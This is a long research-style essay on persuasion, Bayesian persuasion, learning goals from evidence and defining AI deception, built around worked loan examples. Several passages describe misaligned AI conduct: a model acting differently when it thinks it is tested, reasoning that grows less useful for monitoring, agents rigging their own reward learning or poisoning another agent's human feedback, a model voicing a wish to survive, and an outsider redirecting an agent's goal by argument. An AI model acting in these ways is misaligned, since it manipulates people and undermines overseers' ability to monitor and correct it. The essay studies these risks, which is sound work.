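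*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one method for translating a model's activations into text. It uses two copies of the model. One turns activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. Training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings by other means. They also had AI investigators examine a deliberately misaligned model, and the investigators with this tool did better than those without it.

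Other tools identify the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved one such tool by discarding groups of activations that gave poor readings. The new version more reliably shows the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

One of the simplest ways to read a model is to read the reasoning it writes out before answering, but this reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

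Anyone who holds a current network's weights can change every one of them, but researchers can interpret only parts of what the network does. An owner who suspects tampering can compare the weights with a clean copy and see at once whether they differ, but it is much harder to find out what goal the altered model now pursues.

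## Persuasion by evidence and argument

A persuader does not have to find or edit anything inside the target. A can show B a document and leave the rest to B, but A then depends on how B revises its beliefs. An ideal reasoner follows Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | A is reliable) / P(evidence | A is unreliable)

In one version of the machine case, A is either a reliable borrower, who will return the machine, or an unreliable one, who won't. B thinks the two equally likely, so its odds are 1 to 1. If reliable borrowers are three times as likely as unreliable ones to have a reference from a previous lender, a reference moves the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. B lends because this is above its cutoff of 60%. That cutoff is the same as odds of 3 to 2, so evidence just over 1.5 times as likely to come from a reliable borrower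 as from an unreliable one would have been enough. If B had started at 10%, A would have needed evidence more than 13.5 times as likely to come from a reliable borrower, and if B had started at zero, no evidence could have raised its estimate.

How impressive the evidence looks matters only through this ratio. A glowing letter that any borrower can buy leaves B at 50%.

The values that B puts on the outcomes, 8 and −12, appear nowhere in the rule, so evidence leaves them as they were.

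### Goals that rest on beliefs

Many of an agent's desires depend on its beliefs, which evidence can change. Rahwan, Sonenberg and Dignum (2003), in *Towards Interest-Based Negotiation*, imagine a man trying to buy a station wagon. The seller can't lower the price, so she suggests a sedan. The buyer says he needs a big car for his big family. She tells him that modern sedans are roomy enough for one, which he didn't know, and he agrees to look at them. His desire for a wagon was instrumental, so he could give it up once he learned that a sedan would serve the same purpose.

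In this model, a goal depends on several beliefs, and a persuader can challenge any of them. Suppose someone plans to fly to Sydney to present a paper at a conference. A persuader could show them that the conference has been cancelled, so the trip has no purpose, or that their bank account is empty, so they can't go unless they find another way to pay. The persuader could also dispute that the trip would serve its purpose.

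The persuader has to know what the supports are. The car seller, for example, made progress only after the buyer gave his reason. In another example from Rahwan and colleagues, two children fight over a banana. One wants to eat it, and the other wants the peel for the teacher to slip on. Once they exchange reasons, they can both get what they want without changing their aims.

Some goals have no such supports. A buyer who simply likes green cars can keep wanting one whatever the seller says. Rahwan and colleagues argue that an agent may show that another agent's belief is incorrect, but can only show that its goal is unachievable, useless or unsupported.

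In this model, an agent that gives up a purpose also gives up the goals that served it. Real minds don't always work this way. In Herd and colleagues' example, a Christian stayed committed to charity after losing his faith, though an argument against God's existence would have changed that commitment if he had heard it early enough.

### Can argument reach a final goal?

David Hume's *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), gives the classic argument that reasoning alone can't produce a motive. Hume divides reasoning into two kinds. The first, mathematical reasoning, concerns relations between ideas. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts, and the sum alone wouldn't move him to act. The second is reasoning from experience. We use it to learn what causes what, but this knowledge won't move us if we care about neither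 the cause nor the effect. Hume then argues that reason can't oppose a desire, since only a contrary impulse could do that and reason supplies none.

Hume also argued that a desire, unlike a belief, doesn't represent the world, so it can't conflict with the facts. He allowed that people call a desire unreasonable when it rests on a false belief about what exists or leads someone to choose means that won't work, but in both cases the fault is in the belief. If I want a fruit because I think it tastes excellent, he wrote, "whenever you convince me of my mistake, my longing ceases". But he saw nothing contrary to reason in preferring the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger.

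The expected-utility formula has the same structure, since evidence can change P but not U. In his orthogonality thesis, Nick Bostrom similarly argues that a possible mind could combine more or less any level of intelligence with more or less any final goal. He allows for some exceptions. A complicated set of motives may need some minimum of processing power, and a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

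Hume's opponents think that reason can guide our choice of ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* describes two main positions. Realists hold that facts about what we have reason to do exist independently of our deliberations, and that we can get them right or wrong. Kantian constructivists deny that such facts exist independently of the will, but think that willing anything commits us to certain principles. Christine Korsgaard, who holds the Kantian view, argues against Hume in *Skepticism about practical reason* (1986) that doubts about whether reason can motivate us depend on a prior doubt about whether it gives any guidance on what to do. If it does, Hume has not shown that a rational agent would fail to be moved by that guidance. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, she adds that nothing requires us to take the means to our ends unless some principle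 determines which ends we should adopt.

These arguments mostly concern whether a reasoner with bad ends is making a mistake, but A needs to know whether B will change. People sometimes accept that they ought to do something and still don't intend to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that realists can explain this easily because they treat the judgement and the intention as separate states. They find it harder to explain how the judgement ever produces the intention. An agent that picks options by the formula with a fixed U would be an extreme case, because it could become certain that it had reason to want something else without any effect on U. The same conclusion would change the ends of a mind that revises them to match its beliefs about what they should be. Even if the realists and Kantians are right about what reason requires, A would still need to find out which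 kind of mind B has.

A post on the Oxford University Press blog (2015) argues that even if reflection led all rational agents to the same ends, this would apply only to agents with conscious goals, plans and values, and that a superintelligent machine might be extremely good at getting what it wants without having these. The post also mentions a popular view that rationality requires an agent to refuse to change its desires, as Everitt and colleagues' agent does when it protects its reward function.

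The experience of people who say that an argument changed their deepest aims doesn't settle whether arguments can do this. Hume thought that some desires, such as kindness to children or a general wish for good, are so calm that we mistake them for reason. On his account, an argument that seems to overturn a final goal has really drawn attention to another desire or shown that the goal was instrumental all along. That may often be true, but almost any case can be redescribed this way, so it is hard to say what would count against his account.

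If an agent is unsure what its final goal is, it may treat an argument about ends as evidence about that goal. Persuading it then doesn't depend on whether reason can overturn a settled goal.

### Choosing in advance what to reveal

Even with B's goals fixed, A can gain a lot by choosing what B learns. For example, A can get a loan five times in six by using a test that every reliable borrower and two-thirds of unreliable ones pass. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this Bayesian persuasion. The influencer chooses a rule for what it will reveal before anyone knows the answer, and can't change the rule afterwards.

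To see why A can't do better, suppose the result comes as a report that says either "reliable" or "unreliable". It always says "reliable" when A is reliable, and says so with probability x when A is not. After a report of "reliable", B's belief is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5x) = 1 / (1 + x)

This is exactly 60% when x is two-thirds. At 60%, B gets the same from lending as from refusing, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent target does what the influencer prefers.

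B then lends 83% of the time. Out of six typical borrowers, it gains 8 on each of three loans and loses 12 on each of two, which comes to zero. Other values of x give these results:

| Chance that an unreliable A gets a report of "reliable" | B's belief after that report | How often B lends | B's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | +4 |
| One-third | 75% | 67% | +2 |
| Two-thirds | 60% | 83% | 0 |
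| 1 | 50% | Never | 0 |

A does best in the third row, where B gets nothing. If A makes the report any more lenient, B's belief after "reliable" drops below 60% and A gets no loans.

As Bayes' rule requires, B's possible later beliefs average out to its starting belief: 5/6 × 60% + 1/6 × 0% = 50%. If s stands for what the report says, the general proof is

Σₛ P(s) × P(reliable | s) = Σₛ P(reliable and s) = P(reliable)

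If B expected the report to make it more confident on average, it should already have been more confident. The converse also holds, and it is what makes A's problem tractable: for any spread of later beliefs with the right average, some rule produces it. *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (2026) traces this equivalence to a lemma by Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the recipe:

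P(s | type) = P(type | s) × P(s) / P(type)

For a report of "reliable" about an unreliable borrower, this is 40% × 5/6 ÷ 50%, or two-thirds.

A therefore only has to decide how to spread B's beliefs. Confidence above 60% is wasted because B would lend at 60% anyway, and any confidence B still has when it refuses is wasted too. The best spread therefore puts B at either 60% or zero. B then lends with a probability equal to its starting belief divided by 60%, so a B that started at 30% would still lend half the time. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this pattern is fairly general. When the target takes the action that the influencer likes least, it is certain that the action is right, and when it remains uncertain, it is usually indifferent between two actions.

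"Bayesian Persuasion" gives the example of a prosecutor facing a judge who convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. In the example, 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor designs an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. Half of those incriminated are therefore guilty, which is enough for the judge to convict them. She convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% of all defendants are innocent.

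A cannot always gain by informing B. If B started at 70%, it would lend without any report, and A could do no better than to keep it uninformed. The outcome also depends on B's choice being all-or-nothing. If A's payoff instead rose smoothly with B's confidence but at a diminishing rate, A would lose more from a fall in B's confidence than it would gain from an equal rise, so it would reveal nothing. If the payoff rose at an increasing rate, A would reveal everything.

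B can always ignore the report, so by its own estimate it can't do worse on average than it would without one. A also has to know B's cutoff. If the true cutoff were 61%, B would refuse after every report and A's rate would fall from 83% to zero. An influencer that is unsure of the cutoff has to make its report somewhat more accurate to be safe, and B benefits from the extra accuracy.

### What happens without commitment

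A would like to break its rule whenever the report comes back "unreliable". If A could change the wording and B couldn't check, every report would say "reliable", B's belief would stay at 50%, and nobody would get a loan. A therefore benefits greatly from being able to commit to the rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that an influencer can't gain more in any other communication game than it can with full commitment.

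They give several situations in which commitment is realistic. American prosecutors have a legal duty to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. A school can adopt a coarse grading policy and stick to it. Major medical journals accept a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone.

Now suppose that A makes no commitment, but B can check whatever A shows it, so A can hide evidence but can't fake it. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) studies a salesman in this position, who has several pieces of data about a product and earns more commission the more the buyer orders. If disclosure costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, the buyer assumes that whatever is missing is very bad, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything.

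CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) sets out this reasoning, which economists call unravelling, step by step. Suppose five borrowers have certified return rates of 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%, and B asks for a smaller deposit the more it trusts a borrower. If all five kept quiet, B would treat each of them as average, at 50%. The 90% and 70% borrowers would do better by showing their records. The remaining three would then average 30%, so the 50% borrower would show its record too. That would leave an average of 20%, and the 30% borrower would follow. Only the 10% borrower would gain nothing by showing its record, so B would know that a silent borrower had a 10% return rate.

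In the original case, where A is either reliable or unreliable, a reliable A that can prove its reliability does so, and B refuses anyone who stays silent. B then lends 50% of the time and gains 4 on average, as in the first row of the table. When A could commit, B lent 83% of the time and gained nothing. By being sceptical of silence, B gets the full value of the information, provided that A knows its own type and B knows that A could have proved it.

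B's scepticism can also help A. Suppose A publicly chooses the lenient test but sees the result in private. If the result is a fail, A would rather say nothing, but B knows which test A took and treats silence as a fail. A may as well report the result, so the outcome is the same as if it had promised to. Kamenica (2019) describes how publicly choosing what to learn, then disclosing it in a way the target can verify, is equivalent to full commitment.

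B has a harder time judging A's evidence when it doesn't know how much A could have shown it. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) considers cases where A runs tests in secret and reveals whichever results it likes, such as a drug company that includes only some of its trials in an application for approval. B can verify the results it sees but doesn't know how many other tests there were. Under these conditions, A can still do exactly as well as with full commitment.

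Their construction can be applied to the machine. A uses a test that every reliable borrower passes and that half of unreliable borrowers also pass. It can always take the test once, and after each attempt there is an even chance that it can take it again. It repeats the test as often as it can and shows B a single pass if it has one. An unreliable A fails every time with probability

1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3

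so it has a pass to show two-thirds of the time. Taken at face value, one pass would put B at 67%. B suspects that A may have hidden some failures, and discounts the pass to 60%, which is just enough for a loan. B's suspicion is entirely justified and it reasons correctly, but A still gets its 83%. All that B's scepticism has done is to force A to use a stricter test.

Arieli and Stewart's main result requires two conditions. The influencer must always be able to run at least one test, and the target must have a response bad enough for the influencer to deter it from departing from the expected pattern. In the machine case, B can refuse the loan if A presents an unfamiliar test. If the influencer may have had no chance to run a test, that could explain its silence, and the result holds only if the lack of a chance is unlikely enough.

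People are often less sceptical than these models assume. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which senders could disclose or withhold what they knew. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and their expectations of receivers' reactions were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Unravelling stops early with such receivers, because a sender with mediocre news does better by saying nothing.

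### Arguments that bring no new facts

B can learn from an argument that only draws out what B already knows, because real agents don't reason perfectly. An ideal reasoner would learn nothing from it, except perhaps something about A from A's choice of topic. In the logic that Kraus and colleagues built for their negotiating programs, an agent need not believe everything that follows from its beliefs, and may even hold contradictory beliefs without noticing.

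Suppose B's files contain enough to work out that A returns 80% of what it borrows, but B has read only a few pages and guesses 50%. A can change B's decision by telling it which page to read. This is the most benign form of persuasion, and it moves B closer to what it would have concluded with more time.

The same limits let A push B away from that conclusion. Suppose B's files contain ten independent considerations about A, five that double the odds that A is reliable and five that halve them. The order of multiplication doesn't change the product, so an ideal reasoner that starts at 50% will finish at 50% and refuse. But suppose B is busy and stops as soon as its estimate reaches 80% or falls to 20%. If A raises two favourable points first, the odds go from 1 to 1 to 4 to 1, B reaches 80%, and it lends. If a rival raises two unfavourable points first, B reaches 20% and refuses. Either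 of them can decide the outcome by speaking first, using only true points that were already in B's files.

B could try to correct for this as it corrected for hidden test results, by assuming that A has picked its best points. But to know how much to correct, B needs some idea of what A left out, and working that out may take as long as reading the files. B can protect itself with less effort by choosing the order in which it considers things, or by hearing from A's rival before it decides, as courts do. Milgrom mentions that his kind of model could help to show how well such adversarial systems inform a decision-maker.

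The persuader also has to allow for how its target departs from Bayes' rule. *Inertial Updating* (2023) applies a broader family of updating rules to Kamenica and Gentzkow's problem. If the target only distorts its starting probabilities, the best signal keeps the same general form, but other departures from Bayes' rule can change it greatly. A persuader that wrongly assumes that its target follows Bayes' rule may therefore design the wrong signal.

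Limited reasoners may also appear to change their final goals when they have not. The agents that Kraus and colleagues describe can have conflicting desires, such as earning money today and going on holiday. At any moment, an agent pursues a consistent subset of its desires and plans accordingly. A persuader who talks about the beach may lead it to drop the goal of working today, even though it wants money as much as before. An observer who saw only the agent's current goals would conclude that the conversation had replaced one of them. Reminding the agent of its rent would test this conclusion, because an agent that still wants money may take up the goal of working again.

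## Changing a goal that the target works out from evidence

Evidence can change a target's final goal if the target is unsure about it, but not if the target holds it fixed. A goal learner treats its final goal as unknown, so it gives each candidate goal a probability and revises these probabilities based on what people say or do.

Suppose B now looks after the machine for an owner and wants whatever the owner wants. The owner may want the machine shared, which makes lending worth 8, or kept at home, which makes lending worth −12. If p is now the probability that the owner wants it shared, lending is still worth 20p − 12, and B still lends when p is above 60%.

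B starts with 50% on each goal and refuses. Then the owner leaves a message, "share it", and B knows that such messages get the owner's wishes right 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, p becomes

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90%

Lending is now worth +6, so B lends. "Keep it" would have taken p to 10%. A second "share it" would take p to about 99% if its errors were independent of the first one's, while a "keep it" after a "share it" would bring p back to 50%.

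Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, gives the general rule for such an agent. In the notation used so far, it is

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a, e) × Σᵢ P(Uᵢ is correct | o) × Uᵢ(o)

Each Uᵢ is a candidate utility function, and an outcome o includes what the agent learns along the way. Evidence changes how much each Uᵢ counts, but it still can't alter the functions themselves. One could also say that B has a single fixed goal, to do what the owner wants, and only learns what that involves. Either way, one message makes B stop guarding the machine and start handing it out.

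Because the rule adds up scores from different candidates, whoever sets their scales influences B without sending it any messages. If the designers had scored the "keep" goal on a scale ten times as large, lending against the owner's wishes would lose 120 points, and B would need to be almost 94% sure before it lent.

Researchers often model this situation as an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant act for a shared reward that only the person knows. Early versions had around ten possible goals or fewer, but *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient methods for repeated games of this kind. With these methods, the pair does at least about 63% as well over time as the best joint plan, and guaranteeing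 a larger fraction is computationally intractable.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what an assistant infers from a person's action depends on its whole model of how that person chooses. A can therefore also steer B by changing B's model of the owner. If A convinces B that the owner is being sarcastic and means the opposite, "share it" moves p to 10%, even though the message hasn't changed.

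### Choosing the statement or the speaker

If A can plant the message and B doesn't suspect it, B will always read "share it" and always lend. It expects +6 each time, but by the owner's real wishes it averages −2. Suspicion protects B only if it is fairly strong. Let r be the probability B gives to A having planted the message. "Share it" then favours the "share" goal by a ratio of

(0.9(1 − r) + r) / (0.1(1 − r) + r)

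B needs a ratio above 1.5, so it still lends whenever r is below 60%. Forging a message is deception, and so is building a false environment to mislead B about its goal.

A can also choose whom B asks, which requires no false statements. Suppose the owner has several colleagues who honestly report what they think the owner wants, and each is independently right 90% of the time. A first finds out what each would say, then introduces B to one who will say "share it", if there is one.

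| Colleagues A can choose from | Chance that B hears "share it" when the owner wants the machine kept | B's belief if it thinks the choice was random | B's belief if it knows how A chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 19% | 90% | 84% |
| 10 | 65% | 90% | 61% |
| 11 | 69% | 90% | 59% |

If B understands what A is doing, B will still lend if there are ten colleagues, but not if there are eleven. Otherwise, B will lend however many there are.

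In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) tested this kind of influence on models that learn a community's judgments. In their example, Alice tends to call a chatbot's health answers unsafe, and Bob tends to do the same with political answers. An organiser who gives each of them the topic they are strict about will collect more "unsafe" verdicts, even though both judge honestly and do as much work as before. Liu and colleagues simulated such assignments with existing data, using people's past judgments to decide who would judge what. In one design, the share of new answers that the trained model flagged as unsafe rose by 63 percentage points. In three others, it rose by 5 to 9 points, and one of these estimates was compatible with no effect.

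When the model rated hazards in road videos, they could push its scores up or down by about 3.5 points on a 100-point scale, which left a gap of 7.0 points between the models pushed up and those pushed down. The gap nearly disappeared when they shuffled which videos each person's past judgments referred to, so the influence came from knowing who was strict about what. Fixing half of the assignments by a rule that ignored people's judgments cut the gap to 2.8 points.

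The people who answer may have reasons to steer the learner. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) considers an assistant that watches several people act and then serves them all. Each person can gain by acting as if they like something more than they do. A theorem by Allan Gibbard implies that the only methods that never reward this are those that limit the result to two options, let one person choose, or pick at random between such methods. Fickinger and colleagues suggest learning from actions that matter to the people who take them, so that pretending leaves them worse off in some way. In a vote with three voters and three options, the share of possible preferences that gave a voter reason to misreport fell from a third to a ninth with this approach.

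In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) find a similar trade-off when a model is trained on people's comparisons of its outputs. With one existing method, one person who misreports strategically can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. But a method that gives nobody a reason to misreport can do k times worse than the best policy, where k is the number of people. Taking the median of people's estimated preferences leaves only a small incentive to misreport, under extra assumptions about the data and the available policies.

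### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

The learner may also bias its own evidence. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that a language model in training can skew the human preference data it learns from. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives two conditions that would prevent this kind of bias in an agent that learns its reward function while acting on it.

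In one example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on a parent's advice. The banker's reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor's gives 1, because it is easier to succeed as a banker. The child accepts the advice of the first parent it asks.

The first condition is that the learning process is unriggable. Write h for a complete history of the agent's actions and observations, h₀ for the history so far, π for the agent's policy, and ξ for its initial probabilities over possible environments. Each history leads to an average reward function e(h) = Σᵢ P(Rᵢ | h) × Rᵢ. The process is unriggable if, from every h₀,

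Σₕ P(h | h₀, π, ξ) × e(h) is the same for every policy π

The agent may learn a lot, but it can't choose a policy that shifts the expected result. This resembles the rule that a Bayesian agent's expected future beliefs must equal its current ones.

The condition fails if a child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor". The sum equals the banker's reward function if the child asks its mother and the doctor's if it asks its father, so the child chooses its own goal. It will ask its mother even if doing so lowers the reward by 1 under both reward functions, because it then gets 9 instead of 1.

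Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on a grid version of this problem. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the agent went to ask her before collecting the money, though going straight to the money would have earned more under either reward function. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent avoided them and went for the money, because until it asked, it still gave the banker reward function half the weight.

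A goal learner may thus refuse to hear evidence that it can predict. Armstrong's earlier paper describes a related mistake in an agent that is split evenly between valuing cakes and valuing deaths, and can either make one cake or cause three deaths. If the agent judges its later actions by its present, divided values, it gives a value of 1 to asking which goal is right and 1.5 to causing three deaths without asking, so it does not ask. If it instead judges each result by the values it will have learned, as in the rule above, asking is worth 2.

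The second condition is stronger. A process is uninfluenceable if the correct reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent's actions can reveal but not change. In symbols, with m for a possible environment,

P(R | h) = Σₘ P(R | m) × P(m | h, ξ)

If the child knows that its parents agree but not what they agree on, asking either of them reveals a fact that was already settled. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because the odds are even whichever parent the child asks. But it is not uninfluenceable, because the child's choice of parent determines the goal when the parents disagree.

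An agent can exploit this gap. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent is supposed to want that side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the two goals, so that it will want its own side to lose. Each goal still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable, but the agent will make the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that the converse holds in expectation if the set of possible environments is large enough.

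They also show how to make any process uninfluenceable, by tying the goal to what would have happened under some fixed policy. For example, an agent told to follow whatever someone will write in an envelope in an hour can write the note itself, but it gains nothing by doing so if its goal is instead what that person would have written had the agent never been switched on. The drawback is that people must settle a lot in advance, because a process that lets them modify it as it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

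All of this concerns an agent's influence over its own learning. Armstrong and colleagues do not extend it to an outsider's influence. One way to do so is to hold the target's policy fixed and require its expected goal to be the same whatever the outsider does. Whether this condition holds depends on whose probabilities are used to calculate the expected goal. Suppose the owner's sister will tell B to share the machine and the owner's brother will tell B to keep it, but B doesn't know which sibling will say which. By B's probabilities, B's expected goal is the same whichever sibling it asks. A knows both answers, so by A's probabilities the choice of sibling determines B's goal. A designer who checked the condition using only B's probabilities would miss this dependence.

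If B's goal depended on a note that the owner sealed yesterday, A could no longer change what the correct goal was. But A could still change what B believed the goal was, by forging the note or choosing which honest witnesses B heard from. If B's process for working out its goal was riggable, B might even help A steer it towards an easier goal.

The stronger condition, that nothing can influence the agent's learning, doesn't make a goal harmless either. A commenter on Armstrong's post *Learning and manipulating learning* imagines an agent that is certain from the start that it should maximise how much its teacher smiles. This agent meets the condition, but it has a strong reason to drug the teacher to make them smile more.

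### Spoiling what other agents learn from

When several AI systems learn their goals from different people, one system may gain by interfering with the person another learns from. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2022), a post on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, gives an example in which two people each have an AI assistant during a pandemic. The assistants can make two types of vaccine, which the two people want in different proportions. Each person says which type they prefer, and the assistants then make vaccines. One assistant can poison the other's human so that they give no feedback, and this changes what the other assistant makes.

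Ward proposes giving the assistants a Shared Value Prior, an assumption that all humans have similar reward functions. An assistant can then learn about its own goal from what the other person says, and poisoning that person would destroy this information. The assistant leaves the person alone if it gains more from observing what they would do without interference than from changing their behavior.

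In the machine example, this protection can wear off quickly. Let C be another goal learner that faces the same choice as B for a different owner. C assumes that what B's owner says also matches what C's owner wants 90% of the time. If C is 50% sure that its owner wants to share the machine, hearing B's owner is worth 3 to it, because half the time it will hear "share it" and make a loan worth 6. At 90%, hearing B's owner is worth only 0.36. At 95% it is worth nothing, because even a "keep it" would leave C above 60%, so it would lend the machine anyway. If C could gain 1 by silencing B's owner, it would hold back at 50% but do it once it reached 90%.

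Ward lists this loss of value among the drawbacks. Influence may also be worth more than information from the start. Some harmful acts are informative, since whether someone gives in to a threat reveals what they care about. An assistant might also interrogate people to get as much information as it can. If the assumption of similar values is false, the assistant learns the wrong lesson from other people. A commenter added that if there are many humans, an assistant could learn enough from some of them and then poison the rest.

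Feedback can become useless if an observer can't rule out tampering, even when none takes place. Ward proves this for a manipulator that may be able to make a person behave in any way at all and doesn't care which people it makes behave in which way. The observer can then learn nothing about the person's goals from their behaviour.

### When there is no settled answer to find

So far the owner has known what they wanted, but people often have no settled view. In *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, Armstrong cites a 1950 survey in which 36% of Americans agreed to let communist journalists report freely from the United States. The share was 73% when the survey first asked about American journalists in the Soviet Union. Armstrong thinks it is a mistake to ask which answer reflected their true values. Most of them probably had some attachment to press freedom and some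 to their country, and the first question brought one of these to mind.

In *Defining the ways human values are messy*, Armstrong (2018) calls values contradictory when firm opinions conflict, and underdefined when someone has no strong opinion and their answer depends on the phrasing. Values are changeable when they shift with experience or social pressure, and manipulable when a capable person or AI can push them in a chosen direction by exploiting weaknesses in human thinking.

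Underdefined values are a problem for a goal learner because no fact about the owner settles what the learner's goal should be. If the owner would tell B "share it" after one opening question and "keep it" after another, A can determine B's goal by choosing the order of the questions. No one has to lie, and the owner may sincerely believe whichever answer they give. B could avoid this by fixing a procedure in advance, but someone has to choose the procedure. Armstrong gives the example of whether people's drunken behaviour reveals their true values. Deciding whether to count that behaviour is itself a value judgment, which people will probably make when sober.

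Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many of the answers used to train language models have this problem. Some annotators have no opinion and answer only because they have to, while others form a preference on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistency doesn't prove that someone has no real preference, but the figure shows how often the verdict can depend on which answers the learner counts.

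An assistant may also change the values it is trying to learn. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models this by letting a person's reward function change over time and in response to the AI's actions, so the person may judge the same event differently before and after the AI acts. In this setting, many existing training methods can reward an AI for questionable influence. For example, B's job would be easier if it could persuade its owner to care less about the machine.

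### Which changes of value are legitimate?

B can't avoid the problem by ignoring every change in its owner's values, since people have good reasons to change them. But it is hard to say whether to judge a change by the old values or the new ones, because it may be bad by the old values and good by the new. *The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard, 2018) discusses a related paradox about people who try to change their own values. If the new values follow from the old ones, the person is only working out what they already valued, but if they don't, it is hard to see how the person brought the change about. Callard's solution is that the old values can instead depend on the new ones that the person is trying to acquire.

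Another approach is to judge a change in values by how it happened, whatever the new values are. For example, one person might suspect that they are missing something in opera and go to performances for a year until they love it. Another might come to love it after captors deprive them of sleep and play them arias for weeks. Most people would object only to the second change, plausibly because the first person directed the process and could have slowed it, stopped it or changed course. On this view, a value change is legitimate to the extent that the person determined it themselves and could correct it along the way.

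Legitimacy in this sense comes in degrees. A video service that promotes opera to keep people watching leaves its users free to stop, but may make stopping harder. The test may also be too strict, since someone might endorse a change beforehand, and again on reflection afterwards, even though they could not have stopped it halfway. The test at least gives B a reason to be cautious about a new wish if A produced it and the owner had no chance to resist, even if the owner now sincerely holds it.

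### Agents that revise their account of their own goals

A language-model agent may face similar uncertainty even if nobody designed it as a goal learner. Developers train these agents to divide a request into subgoals and check that each serves the larger purpose. An agent working on a long task could also ask what purpose the request itself serves. Its training provides examples of good behaviour but no definitive statement of the goal behind them. The same examples may fit following the user's instructions, acting ethically, or producing work that graders approve of. These goals would lead to different actions in situations unlike those in training, and the agent can encounter such situations just by imagining them. If it decides that one of these goals was the real one all along and saves that conclusion to memory, it may act on it from then on.

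An outsider could change the agent's goal by arguing that its existing instructions, properly understood, require something else. The outsider would not need to edit the agent or give it a new instruction. The agent could accept the argument as correcting a mistake about its own goal, so it might not resist as it would if someone openly tried to replace that goal.

One objection is that reasoning about a goal doesn't necessarily change it. People can ask whether they want to be thirsty, but they can't decide to stop being thirsty, and training may fix the habit of following instructions just as firmly. But a goal reached by reasoning can override a basic drive, as it does in hunger strikers, who still feel hungry. Training on long tasks also penalises an agent for leaving the task to do something else. That pressure weakens once the agent stays on task during training, so it may not keep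 the agent on task in a situation that gives it a stronger reason to reconsider.

In 2025, users reported long conversations in which OpenAI's GPT-4o began to claim that it was conscious and wanted to survive. The model may have been playing a part the users had suggested. One could test whether an agent has changed its goal or only its description of it by removing the conversation, keeping any notes the agent made, and giving it an unfamiliar choice where the old and new goals would lead to different decisions.

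## Deception through the target's inputs

A forged loan record is a clear case of deception, but the term has no standard definition. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reports that in a review of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games, 39% gave no formal definition.

### A definition based on cause and belief

One formal definition, which Francis Rhys Ward and co-authors developed, appears in a short restatement by Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. It applies to causal models of games. These are diagrams of chance events, decisions and payoffs, with arrows that show what affects what and what each player can see. In such a model, a signaller S deceives a target T about a proposition if:

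1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T has a false belief about the proposition; and
3. S does not believe the proposition.

Belief and intention are both defined by how agents act. T believes a proposition if T acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition was false.

For intention, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If the money were coming anyway, Bob would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to burn anyway, he would still light the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy it. In symbols, an agent that follows policy π intends the outcomes Y if there is an alternative policy π′ for which

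EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π)

and no smaller set of outcomes would do. The last condition keeps side effects like Alice's car out of Y.

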